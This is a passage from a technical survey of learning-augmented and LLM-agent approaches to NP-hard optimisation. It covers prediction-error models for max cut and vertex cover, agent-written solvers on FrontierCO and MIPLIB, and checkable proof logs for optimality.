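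Later results strengthen or extend these. *Constraint satisfaction problems with advice* (Ghoshal, Makarychev and Makarychev, 2025) also uses noisy labels for maximum cut, and its ratio approaches 1 when the average number of neighbours is far above 1/ε². *Learning-Augmented Streaming Algorithms for Approximating MAX-CUT* (Dong, Peng and Vakilian, 2024) estimates the size of the maximum cut, without finding the cut itself, in graphs too large to store whose edges arrive one at a time. Half the number of edges gives an estimate with a ratio of 1/2, and noisy labels raise this to 1/2 + Ω(ε²). The calculation above shows why, since a program needs only one counter for the edges whose ends have different predicted labels. A hub can make this count unreliable, though, because one wrong label affects all its edges.

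Their method needs a rough estimate of ε, which a user may not have. Cohen-Addad and colleagues avoid this by trying many values of ε and keeping the largest cut, but a streaming program that outputs only an estimate of the cut's size cannot check which value of ε is best. *Learning-Augmented Streaming Algorithms for Approximating Boolean Max-CSPs* (2026) removes the need to estimate ε and covers a wider class of problems, in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible by setting each variable to true or false.

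### Predictions on edges

Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions*, get better approximation ratios by assuming more information from the predictions. Every edge carries two predictions, one for each endpoint, and each is right with probability 1/2 + ε. A vertex with 1,000 neighbours therefore gets 1,000 separate predictions. At ε = 0.1, the chance that most of them are wrong is below one in 400 million.

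Their algorithms trust the majority vote at vertices with many neighbours and use classical algorithms elsewhere. For vertex cover, a vertex that the vote includes goes into the cover. If the vote excludes a vertex, all its neighbours go in, because something has to cover its edges. The part of the graph with few neighbours per vertex has classical algorithms with ratios below 2. The combined ratio is

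$$2 - \Omega\left(\frac{\log\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right)$$

which is below 2 by a constant for any fixed ε. For maximum cut, the improvement over 0.878 is about ε² instead of ε⁴.

For independent set, the algorithm guarantees a share of the optimum proportional to ε²/log log(1/ε), regardless of the graph's size. It builds one set from the vertices with few neighbours and another from the votes, then keeps the larger. If the votes select two adjacent vertices, the algorithm removes both. At least one of them was selected by mistake, so it removes at most twice as many vertices as were wrongly selected. A vertex with d neighbours is wrongly selected with probability at most ε/(1+d). Every graph has an independent set of size at least the sum of 1/(1+d) over its vertices, so the expected number of mistakes is at most ε times the optimum.

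Aamand and colleagues tested this algorithm on three social networks of 475 to 50,000 vertices. It always did better than following the predictions alone, but it beat a greedy algorithm only when ε was large enough. In the theorem, the algorithm uses the votes only at vertices with more than about 690 neighbours when ε = 0.1, whereas the experiments used cut-offs of 10 and 15.

In these tests, Aamand and colleagues generated predictions by solving each graph with the exact solver CPLEX and adding independent random errors to the solution, rather than by using a trained network. The tests therefore show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether a network's predictions would satisfy those assumptions.

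### Do a network's errors fit these models?

A deterministic network is either right or wrong about a given vertex, so it can't have a 60% chance of being right. A probability like that has to come from sampling several solutions or from drawing the graph at random. Neither rerunning the network nor copying its answer for a vertex to all 1,000 of that vertex's edges produces independent predictions.

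Errors at different vertices are also unlikely to be independent. A graph network uses the same weights at every vertex, so vertices with similar surroundings tend to get similar outputs, and neighbours receive much of the same information. On an unfamiliar kind of graph, the network may be wrong about most vertices at once.

Even slight correlation between prediction errors can ruin the estimates for maximum cut. For example, suppose a vertex has 10,000 neighbours, all on the same side of the optimal cut, and ε is again 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 between the errors at every pair of neighbours raises the typical error of the estimated sum from 500 to about 5,000, or half the number of neighbours. More neighbours would hardly help, because the shared part of the error does not average out.

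The required amount of independence varies. Cohen-Addad and colleagues need it only for pairs of vertices, and Aamand and colleagues say that independence within groups of four is enough for their vertex-cover proof. Braverman and colleagues need it for groups whose size grows with log n. But the example above would violate even pairwise independence.

Accuracy can also vary between vertices. Suppose a network is always right on a fifth of the vertices and guesses at random on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Dividing by 2ε = 0.2 then makes the estimated sum for a vertex five times too large if the network is always right on its neighbours, and close to zero if it guesses on all of them. Cohen-Addad and colleagues allow for small differences in accuracy, but note that their approach fails when the differences are large.

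A good solver can even look useless in these models. A ring of six vertices has two largest independent sets. If a network returns one of them at random, its answer is always optimal, but each vertex matches a given optimal set only half the time, so ε is zero. The errors are perfectly correlated, since either all six vertices match or none do. Running both solvers and keeping the better answer would always succeed here.

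If NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits, as is usually believed, then no polynomial-size network can satisfy the oracle assumptions on every graph. If a network did give labels with a fixed ε and pairwise independent errors for every graph, combining it with Cohen-Addad and colleagues' algorithm would always beat the 0.878 approximation ratio for maximum cut. Beating that ratio is NP-hard, so the assumptions must fail on some graphs, even if they hold on all those that a particular user meets.

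There is little evidence from real predictors. Braverman and colleagues suggest using graph networks as oracles but leave this to future work. Li, Chen and Guo (2025) used trained networks in *Neural Tractability via Structure*. Their NIC-FPT variant relies on agreement between samples, so it roughly tests whether errors average out. Such agreement would be strong evidence if the samples made independent errors. On small, dense regular graphs, NIC-FPT raised the average independent set from 170.40 to 171.71 vertices. On large, dense ones, it left the average at 221.34, although KaMIS found 238.28. This may be because the samples share errors, or because these graphs have many different good solutions, so the samples agree on few vertices.

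### Guarantees that allow any pattern of errors

One response is to count the errors instead of assuming how they arise, as Antoniadis and colleagues do. Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris (2024), in *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Approximations for Dense Instances of NP-hard Problems*, do this for maximum cut on dense graphs, in which a fixed share δ of all possible edges is present. They ask for predictions on only a small random sample of vertices, whose size grows with log n. If a share e of the predictions in the sample is wrong, the ratio is

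$$1 - \beta - \frac{8e}{\delta}$$

where β is a precision that the user chooses, and a smaller β requires a larger sample. With half of all possible edges present, fewer than 0.8% of the predictions may be wrong if the guarantee is to beat 0.878. Classical algorithms can already get as close to the optimum as desired on dense graphs, but they try every possible assignment to a sample of vertices. The predictions replace that search, so their benefit is speed.

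A user can also run several networks trained on different kinds of graph, along with the approximation algorithm, and keep the best answer. That answer is never worse than the one any single method finds, however wrong the networks are. Combining methods helps most when the networks fail on different graphs, but each added network increases the running time.

If running them all takes too long, the user can choose one in advance by testing them on sample instances. Suppose each network's loss on an instance lies between 0 and 1. By a standard bound, testing N networks on

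$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

random instances ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every network's average loss in the test is within γ of its true average. Here δ is the chance of a misleading test. For 10 networks, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, about 1,200 instances are enough. The network with the lowest test loss is then within 0.1 of the best one. The loss can be measured relative to the approximation algorithm's answer, so this does not require optimal solutions. But the bound covers only averages on the distribution that supplied the test instances. If the instances change, the user still has the approximation algorithm's guarantee, but no longer any assurance about the network.

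*CASP* (2026) calls it "self-defeating" to ask a predictor for the solution to an NP-hard problem. A predictor that reliably gives near-optimal solutions has already solved the problem, and the paper argues that no polynomial-time procedure can make a weaker predictor's advice trustworthy. The second claim is too strong if "trustworthy" means only that bad advice does no harm, since running an approximation algorithm alongside the network ensures that. It is more convincing as an argument against expecting better approximation ratios on every graph. *CASP* instead proposes asking the predictor a strictly easier question and using its answers in a way that keeps the result correct even when they are wrong, and can allow an exact solution in polynomial time when they are good.

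## Can language models write solvers that prove their own answers?

An approximation algorithm can limit how bad a solution gets when a prediction is wrong, but its guarantee is very weak for independent sets on general graphs. A certificate for one particular answer can give a much tighter bound. Most neural solvers output only a solution, so any certificate has to come from another source. Large language models can write programs that output a bound along with the solution.

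In this design the solver is an agent, meaning a language model that writes code, runs it and revises it after seeing the results. The agent receives a description of one instance or a whole class of problems and writes a program to solve it. The survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) sorts the roles of language models in algorithm design into evaluator, optimiser and designer. A model that writes a whole solver is a designer. In LLM4Branch, by contrast, a language model wrote only the formula that chose SCIP's next variable.

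A program written by a language model avoids some of the limits of trained networks. It can backtrack, take as many steps as the instance needs, and apply the same rule to a million vertices as to a hundred. But it has a guarantee only if it either includes an algorithm with a proven guarantee or computes a bound on the optimum. A local search that only returns the best solution it found is a heuristic without a guarantee, even if an agent wrote it.

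### Agents in FrontierCO

Feng and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on all eight problems in FrontierCO. Self-Refine repeatedly improves its own program using feedback. FunSearch evolves many programs and keeps the promising ones, and ReEvo reflects on earlier successes and failures before writing the next version. The table shows their average gaps.

| Agent | Easy instances | Hard instances | All |
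|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo | 7.25% | 19.25% | 13.25% |
| Self-Refine | 8.18% | 22.03% | 15.11% |
| FunSearch | 10.05% | 30.65% | 20.35% |

A missing or invalid answer counts as a gap of 100%, so these averages do not show how good a typical answer was. For example, a program that finds the best known solution on four instances and crashes on the fifth has an average gap of 20%.

On two sets of instances, agents matched or beat the best classical solvers. Self-Refine beat KaMIS on the easy independent-set instances, the largest of which has almost 8 million vertices. Its program first applies reductions, then solves the remaining graph exactly if it is small. Otherwise, it uses local search and combines good solutions into new ones. FunSearch wrote a local search for the hard vehicle-routing instances. Feng and colleagues describe it as better than hybrid genetic search in one place and comparable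 in another, so the difference is probably small.

The exact part of Self-Refine's program relies on the same kind of certificate that proved {a, b, c} optimal on the eight-vertex graph. Algorithms of this type sort the remaining vertices into groups of mutual neighbours and abandon a branch if there are too few groups to beat the best set found so far. When the reductions leave a small graph, the program proves that its answer is optimal, provided the code is correct. On other instances it gives no such proof. FrontierCO scores only the solution, so reporting a bound does not improve an agent's score.

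The same agents did far worse on the travelling salesman problem, although it is closely related to vehicle routing. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models have learned many heuristics but cannot reliably predict which will work, so different runs may use different strategies. Most of the programs used familiar methods such as simulated annealing and large neighbourhood search. On one facility-location problem, the agents often wrote programs that ran out of memory.

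More working time does not necessarily correct a poor choice of strategy. *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* (Azam, July 2026) tested two newer models on an unpublished fibre-network design problem, with and without a mode that keeps the agent working towards a stated goal. Claude Fable 5 found the best solution and was unusually consistent. With the mode on, agents sometimes found a better approach, but at other times they just spent longer on a bad one.

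### One program for a whole class of problems

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) compares asking a language model to solve each problem instance separately with asking it once for a program that solves every instance in a class. When writing the program, the model saw only a description of the problem and broad ranges for its parameters. Each query used one plain prompt with no hints about methods, and the model had up to an hour of Python computing time but no commercial solver. The finished program could not call a language model.

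The tests covered inventory control, queues and the choice of which products to offer, so they are only indirect evidence about graph problems. Choosing products is the closest, since it means picking the subset, often of limited size, that brings in the most revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one program for each of three versions of this problem. On all 3,393 instances, the programs' choices earned at least 99.9% as much as the best result from earlier methods. The programs combined small exact routines, greedy starts and local improvement. Matching the best earlier result proves that a choice is optimal only if the earlier method had already proved that result optimal.

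The programs improved quickly from one model to the next. On six inventory problems with known optima, the program written by GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, produced costs 30% to 79% above the optimum. The program written by GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight months later, came within 0.14% of the optimum on all six. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs also beat the best tuned earlier policy on all 20 larger inventory problems.

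Yet one of the policies they beat, the capped base-stock policy, has a guarantee that they lack. It orders enough to bring total stock up to a target, but never more than a fixed amount at once. Earlier researchers proved that, with the right settings, it costs at most 2.33 times the optimum. GPT-5.6 Sol's rule for fixed delivery times predicts how much stock will remain when the order arrives and adjusts for the uncertainty in that prediction. The rule adds one term to a known policy, and Baek proves no approximation ratio for it. A user could recover the older guarantee, apart from simulation error, by simulating both policies and using the cheaper one.

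A program for a whole class can also fail when the class is too broad. GPT-5.6 Sol did well when Baek asked for a separate program for each type of queueing network, but a single program for all types did substantially worse. Trained networks have similar trouble with unfamiliar graphs, but here the user can read the program to find its assumptions.

### Open instances from MIPLIB

MIPLIB is a public library of mixed-integer programs that researchers use to compare solvers. It lists an instance as open if nobody has reported a proven optimum. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave ten open instances to GPT-6.2 Astra, with one agent per instance. Rybin prompted each agent to find and prove the best possible lower and upper bounds, and to design specialised algorithms to do so. FrontierCO, by contrast, required only a good solution.

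Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the results of the first five tests.

| Instance | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved optimality | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | Proved optimality | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | Proved optimality | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Found a better solution and a tighter bound | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 minutes |

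The bab3 instance, a vehicle-routing problem, has 393,800 variables. For bppc6-06, Gurobi took about 11 hours on 48 processor threads in 2019 to find a solution with a value of 208. Astra proved in 20 minutes that 208 is the optimum. Gurobi's time was for finding the solution and Astra's was for proving that no better one exists, so the two are not directly comparable. The proof is the more notable achievement, because the solution had been known for almost seven years without one.

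Rybin also used problems with quadratic and other nonlinear objectives, and Astra fully solved ten open semidefinite programs. Runs averaged about 30 minutes across all the tests. The agents combined their own heuristics, tree searches and custom proofs, and called open-source linear-programming solvers for parts of the work. The agents could search the internet, and for a few problems someone had already published an optimal solution outside the benchmark sites. Rybin notes that Anthropic had reported similar MIPLIB results two weeks earlier, using 300 Claude Fable 5.2 agents.

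Rybin chose the instances, so the results do not show what share of MIPLIB's open problems such an agent could solve, but they show that an agent can find a proof that general-purpose software had not found in years. One likely reason is that an agent can look for an argument that fits a single instance. For example, branch and bound without cuts needs more than two billion nodes for a graph made of 30 separate triangles, but anyone who notices the triangles can prove the same bound in 30 lines, one per triangle.

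### How to check a proof of optimality

It is easy to check that a solution is valid. For an independent set, a short program goes through the edges and confirms that none has both ends in the set. Checking that a solution is optimal is harder because it requires showing that no other possible solution is better.

An error in a solver's code can therefore go unnoticed. For example, a program might split the eight-vertex graph into the cases v = 1 and v = 0 but, because of a bug, never explore the second. It would then return v and one clique member and report 2 as the optimum. The set is valid, so checking it does not reveal the mistake. Gurobi does not normally output a full proof either, but many people have used and tested it for years, whereas an agent may have written its program minutes ago for this one instance.

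A proof log solves this problem by recording each step of the argument in a form that a small, separate program can check. For satisfiability, the log consists mainly of new clauses that follow from earlier ones. Take a formula with the clauses "x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y" and "not-x or not-y". A solver first logs the clause "x". The checker tests this clause by setting x to false. The first clause of the formula then forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, so x must be true. With x true, the last two clauses also force y to be both true and false, so the formula has no solution. The checker only follows forced values and never has to search. DRAT, a widely used log format, also allows steps that remove some solutions, as long as at least one remains if there were any.

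For integer programs, the log has to justify every bound and show that the cases cover all solutions. On the eight-vertex graph, the shortest search splits on a. If a = 1, its neighbours v, p, q, r and s must be 0, so at most a, b and c remain. If a = 0, the checker can add up five of the edge constraints, three of them multiplied by 1/2:

$$(v+b) + (c+p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(q+r) + \tfrac{1}{2}(r+s) + \tfrac{1}{2}(q+s) \;\le\; 1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{2}$$

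The left side equals the sum of all seven remaining variables, so any set in this case has at most 3.5 vertices, and therefore at most 3. The log lists the two cases and the multipliers. Finding good multipliers requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only addition. The faulty program could not produce a valid log, because the case v = 0 would be missing.

Cuts also need a rounding rule. Adding the three edge constraints of a triangle with vertices x, y and z gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding the right side down gives x + y + z ≤ 1, since the variables are whole numbers. VIPR, a log format for integer programs, records sums, roundings and case splits using exact fractions.

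Exact fractions matter because most solvers calculate with rounded decimals. If the true bound for a case is 4 but a solver computes 3.9999999, rounding down would discard a case that might contain a solution of 4. Solvers use tolerances to avoid such mistakes, but this doesn't prove that none occurred. Approximate multipliers can still be useful if the checker does the final sum exactly. If the three multipliers of 1/2 were 0.49 instead, the sum would leave out 2% of q, r and s. Each of these variables is at most 1, so the bound would rise only from 3.5 to 3.53, which would still prove that 3 is the maximum.

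Of the results above, such logs would be most useful for the MIPLIB proofs. Rybin describes how the agents reached their bounds but does not mention a log in a standard format. Without one, a reader has to follow a different program and argument for each instance, instead of running the same checker on all of them. If agents wrote satisfiability solvers that produced such logs, checking the log would be enough to trust an answer, even if nobody had read the solver's code.

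A log proves a statement about the constraints in the file, so checking it won't catch a constraint that someone left out when writing the problem down. In Rybin's tests the file came from the library, but an agent that starts from a description in words could leave out a constraint and then prove the optimum of the wrong problem.

### What a certificate covers and what it costs

A certificate covers only one answer, so the proof for bppc6-06 gives no assurance about the agent's next instance. The agent may not find a proof for that instance, and there is no advance limit on how long finding one could take. On comp12-2idx, the agent made no improvement in 150 minutes. If NP ≠ coNP, some instances have no short proof of optimality, so no agent can always provide one.

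A program for a whole class can do more if it returns a bound on every run, as the matching algorithm for vertex cover does. An agent could also prove an approximation ratio for its program, which would then hold for every instance. The usual hardness results still apply, whether a person or an agent writes the program. Since an OpenAI model has proved the unique games conjecture, these include the result that no polynomial-time program can guarantee any fixed ratio below 2 for vertex cover if P ≠ NP.

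Using an agent for every instance costs much more than running a small network. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so an agent that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $8. The attention network that Afifi measured for routes with 50 customers used 6.60 joules per instance. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour, which costs well under a dollar in most places, is enough for about 545,000 instances. The network solves much easier problems and proves nothing about its answers, but it is the better choice for a company that needs thousands of decent routes a day and no proofs.

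Asking once for a reusable program narrows the difference. For 19 of Baek's inventory problems, separate queries averaged 37 minutes each, or about 12 hours in total. A single query for the whole class took 10 minutes, and the resulting program took about 3 seconds per instance to set up its policy.

Such a program can also take less computation to develop than a network. A reinforcement-learning study of the same kinds of inventory problem needed about 24 processor-hours to test one training configuration, and its automatic tuning tried around 250, for a total of about 6,000 processor-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's query used at most one hour of Python computing, not counting the computation used to train the language model and to run it on the query.
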